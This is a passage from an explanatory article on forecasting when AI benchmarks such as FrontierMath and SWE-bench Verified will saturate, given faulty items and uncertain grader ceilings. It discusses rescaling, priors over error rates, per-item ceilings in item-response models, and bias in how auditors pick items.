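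The method fails when a model scores above the supposed ceiling. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified seemed to imply a ceiling of 83.6%, but Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0%, which would rescale to 116%. A sigmoid that stops at 100% can't produce such a score. Capping the rescaled score at 100% hides the contradiction and makes every model above the supposed ceiling look equally good. It is better to conclude that the grader accepts answers to many of the faulty tasks and to raise the ceiling, at least for that model. If one model remembers the answers and another doesn't, their scores need to be divided by different ceilings.

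Rescaling also magnifies small errors near the ceiling when forecasters fit a line to log-odds. On version 1 of Tier 4, with a ceiling of 60%, solving one more problem raises the log-odds by 0.14 at a score of 30% and by about 0.8 at a score of 56%. One lucky answer near the ceiling can therefore shift the fitted line substantially.

Epoch AI can also correct only for the error rates it knows. If it divides out the errors in FrontierMath but not those in an unaudited benchmark, the unaudited one will look harder by comparison. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models did well on them. Undiscovered errors would increase that overestimate.

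### Carrying an uncertain ceiling through to the date

When the error rate is uncertain, the forecaster can draw the ceiling from a range of values, as Lifland and Jurkovic did for RE-Bench. This distribution is called a prior because it represents what the forecaster believes before looking at the scores. Each draw is fitted separately to predict a date, and draws that give no date count as "never" and stay in the total.

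Take a forecaster in mid-May 2026 who has just read that a third of FrontierMath's problems are probably faulty. Some of the flags may be wrong, and the review may have missed other errors, so any error rate from 25% to 45% seems equally likely. That puts the ceiling between 55% and 75%. The curves through the two Tier 4 scores then give:

| Ceiling | Raw score of 60% | 95% of the attainable score |
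|---|---|---|
| 55% | Never | Mid-July 2026 |
| 65% | Early September 2026 | Mid-October 2026 |
| 75% | Mid-July 2026 | Mid-December 2026 |

The forecaster can estimate a one-in-four chance that no model will ever score 60% on version 1. The median date for reaching 95% of the attainable score is mid-October, and the middle 80% of dates run from early August to the end of November. This range reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling. A full forecast would also randomly sample the errors in the scores.

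The scores can update the prior, because a ceiling whose curve fits them badly should get less weight. In practice, a whole year of scores changes the prior very little and is much weaker evidence about the ceiling than the May notice. A curve through the July and May scores is at 33% in late January if the ceiling is 60%, and at 27% if it is 100%. The actual record was 31%, with a standard error of almost 7 points. If the other two scores are treated as exact, the January record favours the 60% ceiling by odds of only about 1.2 to 1.

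A prior for the ceiling should come from an audit. Suppose auditors check 50 randomly chosen items and find 10 faulty. The error rate is then about 20%, with a standard error of 5.7 points. If the grader gives strong models credit on 3 of those 10, the chance g that it accepts a good answer to a faulty item is about 0.3, and the ceiling is about 86%. Ten items are very few for estimating g, so the forecaster should draw the error rate and g from wide distributions and calculate a ceiling from each pair.

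The choice of target matters as much as the prior. If the target is a share q of the attainable score, the saturation threshold s equals q × L, and the formula for the date becomes

saturation date = t0 + (1/k) × ln( q / (1 − q) )

The ceiling no longer appears in the logarithm and affects the date only through k and t0, so any ceiling above the current record gives a date. However, a leaderboard does not show what share of the attainable score a model has reached. The 48% on Tier 4 was 53% of the attainable score under the error rate Epoch AI assumed in 2025, and 80% under the one it published in 2026. A forecast of this kind needs a rule for handling changes in the estimated ceiling, and it should name the benchmark version.

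### A separate ceiling for each item

A single ceiling treats all the items as a block. The four-parameter item-response model that Land and Bikel used to search for wrong answer keys gives each item its own upper limit. For a forecast, the useful quantity is the average over all n items:

expected score = (1/n) × Σ [ c_i + (d_i − c_i) × σ( a_i(θ − b_i) ) ]

As in Land and Bikel's formula, c_i and d_i are the lower and upper limits for item i, b_i is its difficulty, a_i is its steepness, and θ is the model's ability. As θ grows, the expected score approaches the average of the d_i, which is the grader ceiling. If ability rises steadily with time, the formula also gives the date when the expected score reaches a given level below that ceiling. The curve is a sum of many small S-curves, so it can have plateaus and bends that a single logistic curve lacks.

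This correction would require every model's result on every problem, whereas an ordinary fit needs only the averages. The 285 private problems in version 2 of Tiers 1–3 would need 1,140 parameters, four per problem, plus an ability for each model. Most of the results provide no information about d_i, because a weak model fails a hard problem whether or not the answer key is right. If only five models are strong enough to solve a problem and four of them are marked correct, the estimate of d_i is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.18.

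An item that every model fails is the hardest case because a d_i of zero and a very high b_i fit the results equally well. Running the same model many times doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Epoch AI picked ten FrontierMath problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. To show why this wasn't conclusive, Epoch AI imagined a problem whose solution has ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Each attempt then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. If all ten problems had been like that, there would still have been a 38% chance that all 1,000 attempts failed.

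The simpler model that Truong and colleagues use to find suspicious items can't represent a ceiling, because its only item parameter is difficulty and every item's curve rises to 1. A practical compromise is to use it to choose items for experts to check, then fix the upper limits by hand. Approved items get a d_i of 1, faulty items get an estimate of g, and unchecked items get an average that reflects their error rate. The forecaster then has far fewer parameters to estimate, and the information about the ceiling comes from the experts' review of the questions.

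### Where auditors look

All these corrections depend on an error rate, and auditors rarely choose items at random, so the rate depends on which items they checked. For example, a forecaster who applied the 59.4% error rate from OpenAI's audit to all of SWE-bench Verified would get a ceiling near 41%, even though the audit covered only tasks that models often failed.

The objection is weaker for the ceiling than for the error rate. An item lowers the ceiling only if the grader rejects good answers to it, and strong models tend to fail such items. Suppose the best model fails 100 of a benchmark's 300 items. Auditors check 50 of those and find 20 faulty, then check 50 of the 200 items it passed and find 2 faulty. Scaling up gives 40 faulty items among the failures and 8 among the passes, an overall error rate of 16%. If a fully capable system would also be marked correct on those 8, only the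 40 lower the ceiling, to about 87%. An audit of the failures alone would have found the same ceiling if the auditors had divided the 40 faulty items by all 300 items.

Auditing only the items that models failed misses faulty items that models passed because they had memorized the answer key. A capable model that had not memorized the key would be marked wrong on those items. Auditors should therefore also check some items that models passed.

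A more serious bias arises when auditors can see the models' answers. If several strong models agree on a wrong answer, a reviewer may change a correct key to match. This raises both the measured error rate and the scores on the repaired benchmark, so comparing the two versions can't reveal the bias. FrontierMath may have this bias because its review was AI-assisted. In its favour, Epoch AI promised a thorough human review of the flags, and the final 42% was higher than the third that the AI-assisted review had flagged by May. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on version 2 of Tier 4, so the grader accepts some answer to every private problem, but this doesn't show that all those answers are correct.

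Auditors can reduce the bias by showing reviewers two candidate answers without saying which came from the answer key and which from a model, and by mixing in items that nobody suspects are faulty. A random sample removes the selection problem, but it has to be large. If a fifth of the problems in a benchmark of 350 are faulty, auditors need to check about 145 of them to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.
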